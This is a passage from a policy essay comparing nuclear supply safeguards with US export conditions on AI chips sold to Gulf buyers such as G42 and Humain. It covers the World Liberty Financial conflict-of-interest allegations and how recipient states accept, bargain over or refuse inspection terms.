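Critics also suspect a reason that BIS did not list. In January 2025, days before President Trump took office, Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi entity backed by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026), summarising The Wall Street Journal's account, reports that about $187 million of the first $250 million payment went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. The price valued the company at about $1 billion, although it had reportedly not yet launched a product.

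In March 2025 MGX, an Emirati investment company that the sheikh also chairs, said it would invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. On 1 May Eric Trump, the president's son, disclosed that MGX would pay in USD1, a World Liberty token designed to hold the value of a dollar. The deal gave the new token a major source of business, although the money went to Binance and not to the Trumps. Two weeks later, during the president's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced their AI partnership. The Commerce Department approved chips for G42 that November and issued the UAE rule the following July.

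In June 2026, Senate Democrats linked these events, alleging that the UAE had received a series of favourable decisions after its investment (IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026)). When the rule came out on 10 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "corrupt". She said the president's financial disclosure showed a $263 million windfall related to the World Liberty stake (CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)).

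On 22 October a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing token, sued Trump, World Liberty and Witkoff on the company's behalf. According to FintecDaily, he claims that the Emirati deals broke the constitutional rule against officials taking foreign gifts and harmed Circle's business.

Those involved reject the allegations. World Liberty says it follows all US laws, according to Henderson's *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (2026). The company and the White House deny any conflict of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated, reports that the president told an interviewer he knows "nothing" about the company. Binance's chief executive said that MGX chose the token and that Binance gave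 it no special treatment. The Commerce Department attributes the rule to the UAE's defence partnership and its support in the war.

The order of events fits the critics' account but doesn't prove it. According to CNBC, nothing in the rule shows that the crypto dealings influenced the department. The November 2025 approvals are also weak evidence for the allegation. They came ten months after the stake, allowed G42 far fewer chips than it had sought, and allowed Saudi Arabia's Humain the same number on the same day.

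The July rule is harder to defend, because it favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia and promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX. BIS gave no specific reason for the promise. The reason may be innocent, since MGX is a large investor in American AI companies, but it would be commercial rather than related to security.

### What mixed motives do to the security argument

When a supplier accepts investment, military help and monitoring in the same negotiation, outsiders can't easily tell which terms are needed for security. For example, new sales to G42 under the July 2026 rule no longer carried the licence limits on remote access from China, although Chinese companies still wanted chips. The limits may never have been necessary, or the administration may have given up some protection in return for other benefits.

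The administration's case depends on G42 and the UAE having earned more trust. The preamble offers some support by praising Emirati export controls, but doesn't mention how G42 performed under its earlier licence. BIS then set a new limit on remote access in November, which suggests it still saw a danger.

Mixing motives also makes honest conditions harder to get. If a government thinks investment can replace monitoring, it will treat a request for activity logs as negotiable. The next country may refuse a necessary check because it thinks the supplier would settle for something else.

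The UAE has little to complain about in the July rule. According to Just Security, the administration gave the country, on paper, everything it had asked for, apparently without any new security commitments. If the terms were unfair, they were unfair to people who rely on the checks, such as Americans and their allies, and perhaps to buyers like Humain that have no similar approval. The relevance test therefore protects more than the recipient, because it counts against a supplier that asks for too little as well as one that demands too much for the wrong reasons.

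### The danger is in the buyer's hands

A bank checks a borrower's accounts before it lends, without opening its own accounts to the borrower. Few people object, because only the borrower will be holding someone else's money. A similar argument supports inspecting only the buyer of strategic technology, and it is stronger because misuse could also harm people outside the deal.

A reactor gives its buyer a new source of plutonium. The supplier will be held responsible for supplying it, as Canada was after India's 1974 test. Selling the reactor without safeguards would also violate the supplier's commitments under the NPT. The buyer's neighbours share the danger, but they take no part in the negotiation and have no right to send their own inspectors. Inspections required as a condition of supply may be the best protection available to them at the time of the sale. They may well prefer no sale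 at all to an uninspected reactor next door.

This defence applies only to demands that reduce the danger, and it works better for nuclear safeguards than for chip monitoring. IAEA inspectors report to an organisation that the neighbours can join. G42 reports to the US government, so a country worried about how the UAE is using its chips learns nothing from the reports.

### Who judges the supplier?

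Recipients can reply that the supplier judges its own case. The United States decides what counts as a danger, whether the buyer has met the terms and what happens if it hasn't, and its companies profit from the sale. American officials may sincerely believe that their terms are fair, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Ferguson on which people can exploit others unknowingly if their ignorance is negligent. A supplier that never lets anyone else review its terms can easily make that kind of mistake.

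The supplier also keeps capabilities that it considers dangerous in other hands. The nuclear-weapon states ask other countries to prove that they are not building bombs, while keeping their own. The United States worries about what others might do with its chips, while American companies use them to build the world's most powerful AI models. Other countries would benefit from checks on the suppliers' weapons and AI development too. The NPT at least commits its members to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, but the published Gulf chip agreements contain no comparable promise about American AI.

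The fact that scrutiny is one-sided is a strong argument against letting the supplier decide everything, but a weaker one against inspection itself. Leaving Saudi Arabia's reactors uninspected because American weapons sites are uninspected would not make its neighbours any safer. The recipient can fairly demand a neutral inspector, published criteria and an independent party to settle disputes.

In the nuclear trade, the IAEA inspects buyers, and a few agreements provide for arbitration. In the chip trade, BIS mostly handles both inspections and rulings on violations. It is part of the Commerce Department, which has been pressing the same buyers to invest in the United States.

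## When recipients accept, bargain or refuse

Recipients of nuclear technology have long asked suppliers to stop adding conditions, with little success. Chip buyers complain much less in public, and many of their statements came just after Washington approved something they wanted.

### Four responses to the same terms

A recipient may sign an agreement even if it resents one of the conditions. Its signature shows only that it preferred the deal to its best alternative at the time, and that alternative may be poor if every seller has adopted the same condition. Other evidence is needed to determine whether the recipient approved of the condition.

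| Response | What the recipient does | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Accepts the condition and wants it to exist | It keeps the condition when free to drop it, or imposes it on its own customers | Praise on the day of signing |
| Acceptance under protest | Complies, but says the condition is wrong | It objects on the record before and after signing | Complaints from unnamed officials |
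| Bargaining for relief | Complies while seeking easier terms | It asks for waivers or lobbies for new rules | A change in the terms, which the supplier may have wanted anyway |
| Refusal | Does not accept | It goes without, or buys something worse elsewhere | Tough talk during negotiations |

A recipient's silence about inspection terms is hard to interpret, because a company waiting for its next licence has a reason not to criticise the office that grants it. Complaints can also mislead, since a government hoping for a better offer may exaggerate its objections to the present one. The best evidence of a recipient's view is a choice that requires it to give something up.

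### What the non-aligned states object to

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, speaks at NPT meetings for its members that have joined the treaty. Indonesia presented the movement's views on peaceful nuclear energy at the treaty's review conference in New York in May 2026. The movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) complains of "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, including through "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". It claims a sovereign right to the full national fuel cycle and warns against letting small modular reactors, a newer and more compact type, become a reason for "new benchmarks" that put developing countries at a disadvantage.

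But the group strongly supports one condition of supply. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper for the same conference, says that states outside the treaty should receive nuclear supplies only if they accept full-scope safeguards and join the treaty. This is stricter than the suppliers' 1992 rule, which requires only the safeguards, and it would rule out an exception like the one suppliers made for India.

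The paper argues that treaty members, by contrast, should face no further restrictions from suppliers once they have full-scope safeguards. It also opposes turning "voluntary confidence-building measures", presumably including the Additional Protocol, into legal obligations, and calls on the nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards themselves.

This combination of views dates back to at least 1990, when a committee of the review conference urged all states to adopt the Zangger Committee's export requirements and, in the same passage, asked exporters to make sure that these did not "hamper" purchases for peaceful programmes. A 2024 United Nations meeting record contains both a reaffirmation of the 1995 text on supply conditions and a complaint about restrictions on developing countries.

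The non-aligned states do support the full-scope rule, but this requires little of them, since the treaty already binds them to such safeguards. India and Pakistan belong to the Movement but not to the treaty, so they had no part in the paper, which backs a rule that would cut them off. Even so, the paper makes it hard to argue that developing countries as a whole think a cartel forced the rule on them. They object to the conditions suppliers have added since.

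A bloc's statement is weaker evidence of any single member's position. The UAE belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, yet in 2009 it gave up the fuel cycle that the Movement calls a sovereign right. The UAE might argue that choosing not to use the right was a way of exercising it. The conference did not settle the matter because it ended deadlocked over Iran, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026).

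### Brazil and Argentina resist the Additional Protocol

Brazil has enrichment facilities and no Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Brazil (2026) told the review conference that such protocols are "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and that states need not adopt one to exercise their treaty rights. In a separate statement the same day, Brazil called the right to peaceful nuclear energy "neither conditional nor derivative" and urged the conference not to let "selectivity or coercion" erode it.

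New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, an official's account of the US position, calls the protocol "the de facto international safeguards standard", but Brazil still considers the standard to be the full-scope agreement that the treaty requires.

Brazil's main argument is that it already accepts unusual scrutiny. Since 1991, Brazil and Argentina have run a joint agency, ABACC, through which inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear plants alongside the IAEA. Supply conditions usually lack this kind of reciprocity. Brazil cites the IAEA's finding that nobody has diverted any declared material, but the Additional Protocol is mainly about what a state has not declared. The joint agency is a good reason to trust Brazil more than a country without one, but it doesn't replace the protocol.

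Brazil may also be resisting the IAEA's Additional Protocol to protect technical secrets, although it says it objects on principle. The protocol could open more of Brazil's nuclear industry to inspectors. The country is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which will carry conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium fuel, and is negotiating special inspection procedures that would keep sensitive technical information secret.

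Argentina takes a milder line. At the conference, Argentina (2026) asked to add "voluntary" next to a reference to the protocol and to remove "as soon as possible" from a passage encouraging states to adopt one. It also asked for positive language about export controls. Argentina exports nuclear technology and was chairing the Nuclear Suppliers Group for the fifth time. In its opening statement, it defended the group against hostile "narratives" and said the group makes responsible trade easier. Argentina's ambassador then spoke for the group itself, describing it as a body of "responsible nuclear exporter countries" (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*).

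So Argentina endorses supply conditions in general but bargains over one that would apply to it. These positions can be compatible, because a country may think exports need controls without agreeing to every control. Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group has also helped Argentina and Brazil. They were members when the group wrote its 2011 rule on enrichment exports, which includes a regional alternative to the Additional Protocol that fits their joint agency well. The UAE was not a member and had to negotiate with the United States on its own.

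### South Korea keeps asking, and Jordan says no

South Korea has bargained over the fuel cycle for half a century. In the mid-1970s it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but gave up the purchase under American pressure. It went on to build a large reactor fleet and export reactors. When its nuclear agreement with the United States came up for renewal, it wanted the kind of advance consent that Japan has had since 1988. The new agreement, signed in 2015, instead set up a joint commission that could consider enrichment and reprocessing later. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it supported a process that would lead to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

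South Korea signed an agreement on American terms and complied with it, but spent decades trying to change those terms. It complained partly of unequal treatment, because Japan had received more freedom under the same American law.

The United States wanted Jordan to give up enrichment and reprocessing, as the UAE had done, but Jordan hoped to develop its uranium deposits and refused. In 2010 Khaled Toukan, the head of its atomic energy commission, objected to restrictions that went beyond the NPT and applied only to particular countries or regions. The talks produced no agreement. In 2013 Jordan chose Russia's state nuclear company to build two reactors, but it abandoned the project in 2018 because it could not arrange the finance. Jordan kept its legal freedom to enrich but has not used it, and it still has no power reactor.

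Jordan and the UAE faced much the same demand, and neither had enrichment plants. Jordan had uranium to sell, while the UAE had already decided to rely on foreign fuel. Jordan therefore had more to give up, at least in the eyes of its government.

### Competition, dependence and reward

These cases suggest that recipients get easier terms when they have other suppliers. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe tests a version of that idea in *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market* (2019). She argues that buyers can play competing suppliers off against each other, and that suppliers win orders by relaxing the conditions on how buyers use the goods. Great powers can stop this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, which is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several are bitter rivals.

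A footnote in the article shows how quickly a buyer's options multiply. The number of different groups of *r* suppliers that a buyer can choose from *n* is:

C(n, r) = n! ÷ (r! × (n − r)!)

A buyer needs only one credible rival offer to get better terms, so counting the possible combinations of bidders overstates the advantage of having more suppliers. For example, a buyer that wanted four suppliers to bid against each other could choose them in 210 ways from a group of ten, but in only five ways from a group of five.

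Gheorghe used sources in eight languages, including papers from 20 archives, to identify who supplied each of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She compared this trade with the spread of nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2014, then studied India, South Korea and Romania in detail.

| Period | State of the market | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
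| 1945–1974 | Intense rivalry between the superpowers and no supplier cartel | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | The superpowers cooperate and create the Nuclear Suppliers Group | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | The United States dominates and strengthens the group | 1, while South Africa gives up its weapons |

The pattern fits her theory, but it covers only three periods, and much else changed between them. For example, the NPT came into force in 1970, and many states may have lost interest in weapons for reasons unrelated to the market. In her model of a cartel, one member's objection stops a sale, but in 2001 Russia delivered fuel to India's Tarapur station even though most of the group objected. The evidence that competition weakens conditions is stronger than the evidence of how much a cartel can do.

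The recipient's dependence on the supplier matters, as does the number of sellers. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) examines American threats to punish states that sought nuclear weapons, using a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, sanctions have failed to halt weapons programmes already under way, but Miller finds that the threat of sanctions has deterred states that depend heavily on the United States from starting one.

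A count of the sanctions actually imposed leaves out the governments that were deterred by the threat of them. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight drop the idea because they rely on American trade and protection. The other two go ahead and continue despite American sanctions. The count would show that sanctions failed in both cases, even though the threat of them stopped the other eight governments.

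The same problem affects any study of nuclear agreements, although sanctions are not conditions of supply. A list of signed agreements includes only the buyers that could accept the terms. It omits Jordan, as well as any government that never opened talks because it expected to refuse. A researcher who looked only at the list would overestimate how satisfied recipients are with the terms.

In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) studies rewards rather than threats, and finds in her case studies that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade states to join non-proliferation agreements, above all the NPT. This supports the suppliers' claim that trade can spread inspection as well as reactors. It doesn't show that states welcomed inspection for its own sake. A government that joined to get technology may have accepted safeguards only as a condition of getting it, though it might also have valued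 its neighbours' promises under the same agreements.

Recipients can earn supply in ways that have little to do with safety. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little evidence that non-proliferation norms explain who gets help. He argues instead that suppliers use nuclear aid for political ends, to strengthen friends. Lantis finds that competition for business shapes suppliers' offers at least as much as strategy does. Similarly, the official American reasons for easing a Gulf government's access to chips include its investments and its help in a war.

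### Reactors from Russia and China

A country that wants a reactor without American terms can usually find one. According to IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, Russia and China offer state-backed finance and decide faster than the United States, and Russia's willingness to take back used fuel makes its reactors "particularly coveted". Egypt, for instance, is buying its reactors from Russia with a large Russian loan and has not adopted the Additional Protocol.

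Buying from these suppliers lets a country avoid American conditions, but both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a new customer should still have full-scope safeguards. The buyer mainly avoids an American veto over reprocessing and pressure to accept the protocol or renounce enrichment. It may take on other obligations, since a country that borrows from Russia and buys Russian fuel for decades also depends on its supplier. IGCC expects such relationships to last as long as a century.

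American officials can't win those customers back just by asking for less. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) at Columbia University calls the demand that partners renounce enrichment controversial, but attributes the American industry's difficulties to political, economic and technical factors. Jordan, for example, avoided the American demand and still could not pay for a reactor. But weak sales give buyers some bargaining power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, the American nuclear industry increasingly depends on foreign customers and suppliers.

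The United States has also begun to stop recipients from buying elsewhere. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina-US deal*, the US trade deal with Argentina bars the country from buying reactors, fuel rods or enriched uranium from "certain countries", which the text does not name. These are most likely Russia and China. If so, Argentina has given up the best protection a recipient has against a supplier's future demands, which is the ability to buy from a rival. The trade benefits it gets in exchange may still make the bargain worthwhile, but any later nuclear agreement with the United States will be weaker evidence that Argentina likes the terms.

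### What Gulf buyers say about chip terms

When the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and Humain in November 2025, the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, called the approval "another milestone in the trusted and enduring partnership". The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* also quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, who promised to match in the United States what the company builds at home, "maintaining symmetry and trust at every layer".

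The symmetry he meant was that G42 offered to build data centres in both countries. The United States did not offer matching inspections of American ones. Neither man's remarks show what he thought of the reporting duties, since both had just received something they wanted and would need Washington's approval again.

The ambassador had earlier praised the scrutiny itself, comparing the chip rules to the UAE's "strict safeguards" on nuclear energy. That is better evidence of approval. The UAE has used its strictness as a selling point since 2008. This can be both sincere and useful, because a data centre that American officials trust may attract American customers.

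The UAE also lobbied for years for the relief from licences that it received in July 2026, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* reports that an Emirati minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, described the relief as recognition of the country's export-control and compliance system. On that view, the UAE has already proved what the licences were meant to test and should not have to prove it again.

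This lobbying was bargaining for relief, but it doesn't prove that the Emiratis disliked being monitored. A licence brings both monitoring and delay, and a company losing months on every order has good reason to lobby even if it doesn't object to audits. The July rule removed the delays and the licence conditions together, so we can't tell from the lobbying which mattered more.

In public, Humain emphasised volume. On the day it received approval for 35,000 chips, it announced plans to buy 600,000 for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Chips installed in America do not need an export licence. By building there, Humain can own a great deal of computing power without waiting for BIS or accepting its licence terms for those chips, although American courts and police will have authority over the building.

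### The middle tier protests

The AI Diffusion Rule gave many more governments a reason to complain, because it put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, which capped their chip imports. In January 2025 the European Commission publicly objected that the rule treated EU members differently, and argued that selling to the EU posed no security risk to the United States. Poland, a NATO ally in the middle tier, said it would try to get the decision changed.

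These governments objected mainly to the group in which the United States had placed them. Poland wanted to join the countries with few limits, which would have left the limits in place for others. Like South Korea's complaint about Japan, Poland's suggests that recipients may resent unequal terms even when they accept that some buyers need monitoring. Because the United States never enforced the rule, none of these governments had to choose between accepting it and going without chips.

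### China sets terms of its own

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the United States for tracking and location features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20, which Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell.

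Under its January 2026 rule, the United States then offered China the better H200, subject to conditions. Press reports that month described Chinese customs officers turning H200s away, and officials later allowing a few large companies to buy some. If those reports are right, Beijing accepted some of the chips but chose the buyers itself and limited how much Chinese industry would come to rely on them.

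China's government and its companies want different things. Traders smuggle hundreds of thousands of chips into the country for customers who would rather have Nvidia's products than wait for better Chinese ones. Beijing has reason to worry more about depending on a rival, and about what data American chips might send back to the United States. It can act on that worry because, unlike the UAE, it has a domestic chip industry to support.

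### Could the Gulf buy from Huawei?

Huawei's Ascend chips are the most obvious alternative to Nvidia's. Analysts estimated in 2025 that Huawei's best chip was about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell. Huawei made up for this by linking 384 of its chips into one system, which could do nearly twice as much computing as Nvidia's 72-chip rack but used about four times the electricity. The extra electricity use is less of a problem in the Gulf than in most places, because energy there is cheap.

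Supply was the bigger obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. G42 and Humain together received approval for 70,000 of Nvidia's chips that November. If each does the work of three Ascends, replacing them would take:

70,000 × 3 = 210,000 Ascend chips

That is more than Huawei's whole output for the year, by Kessler's figure. He was defending American export controls, so he had some reason to give a low number, and Huawei planned to make many more chips in 2026. But even if his figure was wrong by half, Huawei would still have had little to spare for the Gulf. In 2025 the company reportedly offered buyers there only a few thousand chips of an older model.

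A buyer also can't easily supplement Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. In May 2025, on the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use them, and her government distanced itself from it almost immediately. G42 had already removed Huawei's equipment to satisfy Washington. Buying Ascends would have risked its access to Nvidia for a supplier that could not meet its needs.

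### Satisfied partners, or buyers with nowhere else to go?

The Gulf record supports two explanations of why the UAE and Saudi Arabia accept scrutiny. They may be satisfied partners that share the American interest in keeping dangerous technology secure, or nobody else may be able to sell them what they want.

The UAE's nuclear agreement is the best evidence that a recipient can be satisfied with strict terms. The country could have bought reactors from Russia, which would not have asked it to give up enrichment. It had announced that it would do so before signing, and has not publicly asked to be released since. Although a wish for American protection may explain some of this, the UAE chose the strictest terms on offer and then advertised them, which comes close to endorsing them.

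For chips, the second reading fits better. Saudi Arabia resisted American nuclear terms while it had other reactor builders to choose from, but it accepted reporting duties on chips and has barely discussed those duties in public. The comparison is imperfect, because Saudi leaders may care more about enrichment than about data centre records. Still, if they accepted American scrutiny of chips because they trusted the United States, it is odd that they resisted American terms for reactors.

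The Emirati record on chips is mixed. G42 volunteered extra monitoring and its government praised the arrangement, but Abu Dhabi lobbied throughout for an end to licensing. The UAE probably likes the partnership and puts up with the scrutiny in order to join it. That would make it a willing buyer, but this is weak evidence that it would choose these terms if Huawei could supply enough chips to fill a five-gigawatt campus.

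The July 2026 rule may eventually provide a better test of whether G42 believes in its logs and location checks, because it can now buy chips without the old licence conditions. Keeping them going would normally suggest that it does, but much less strongly before the April 2027 deadline, while G42 still has to make a good impression, than after a lasting renewal.
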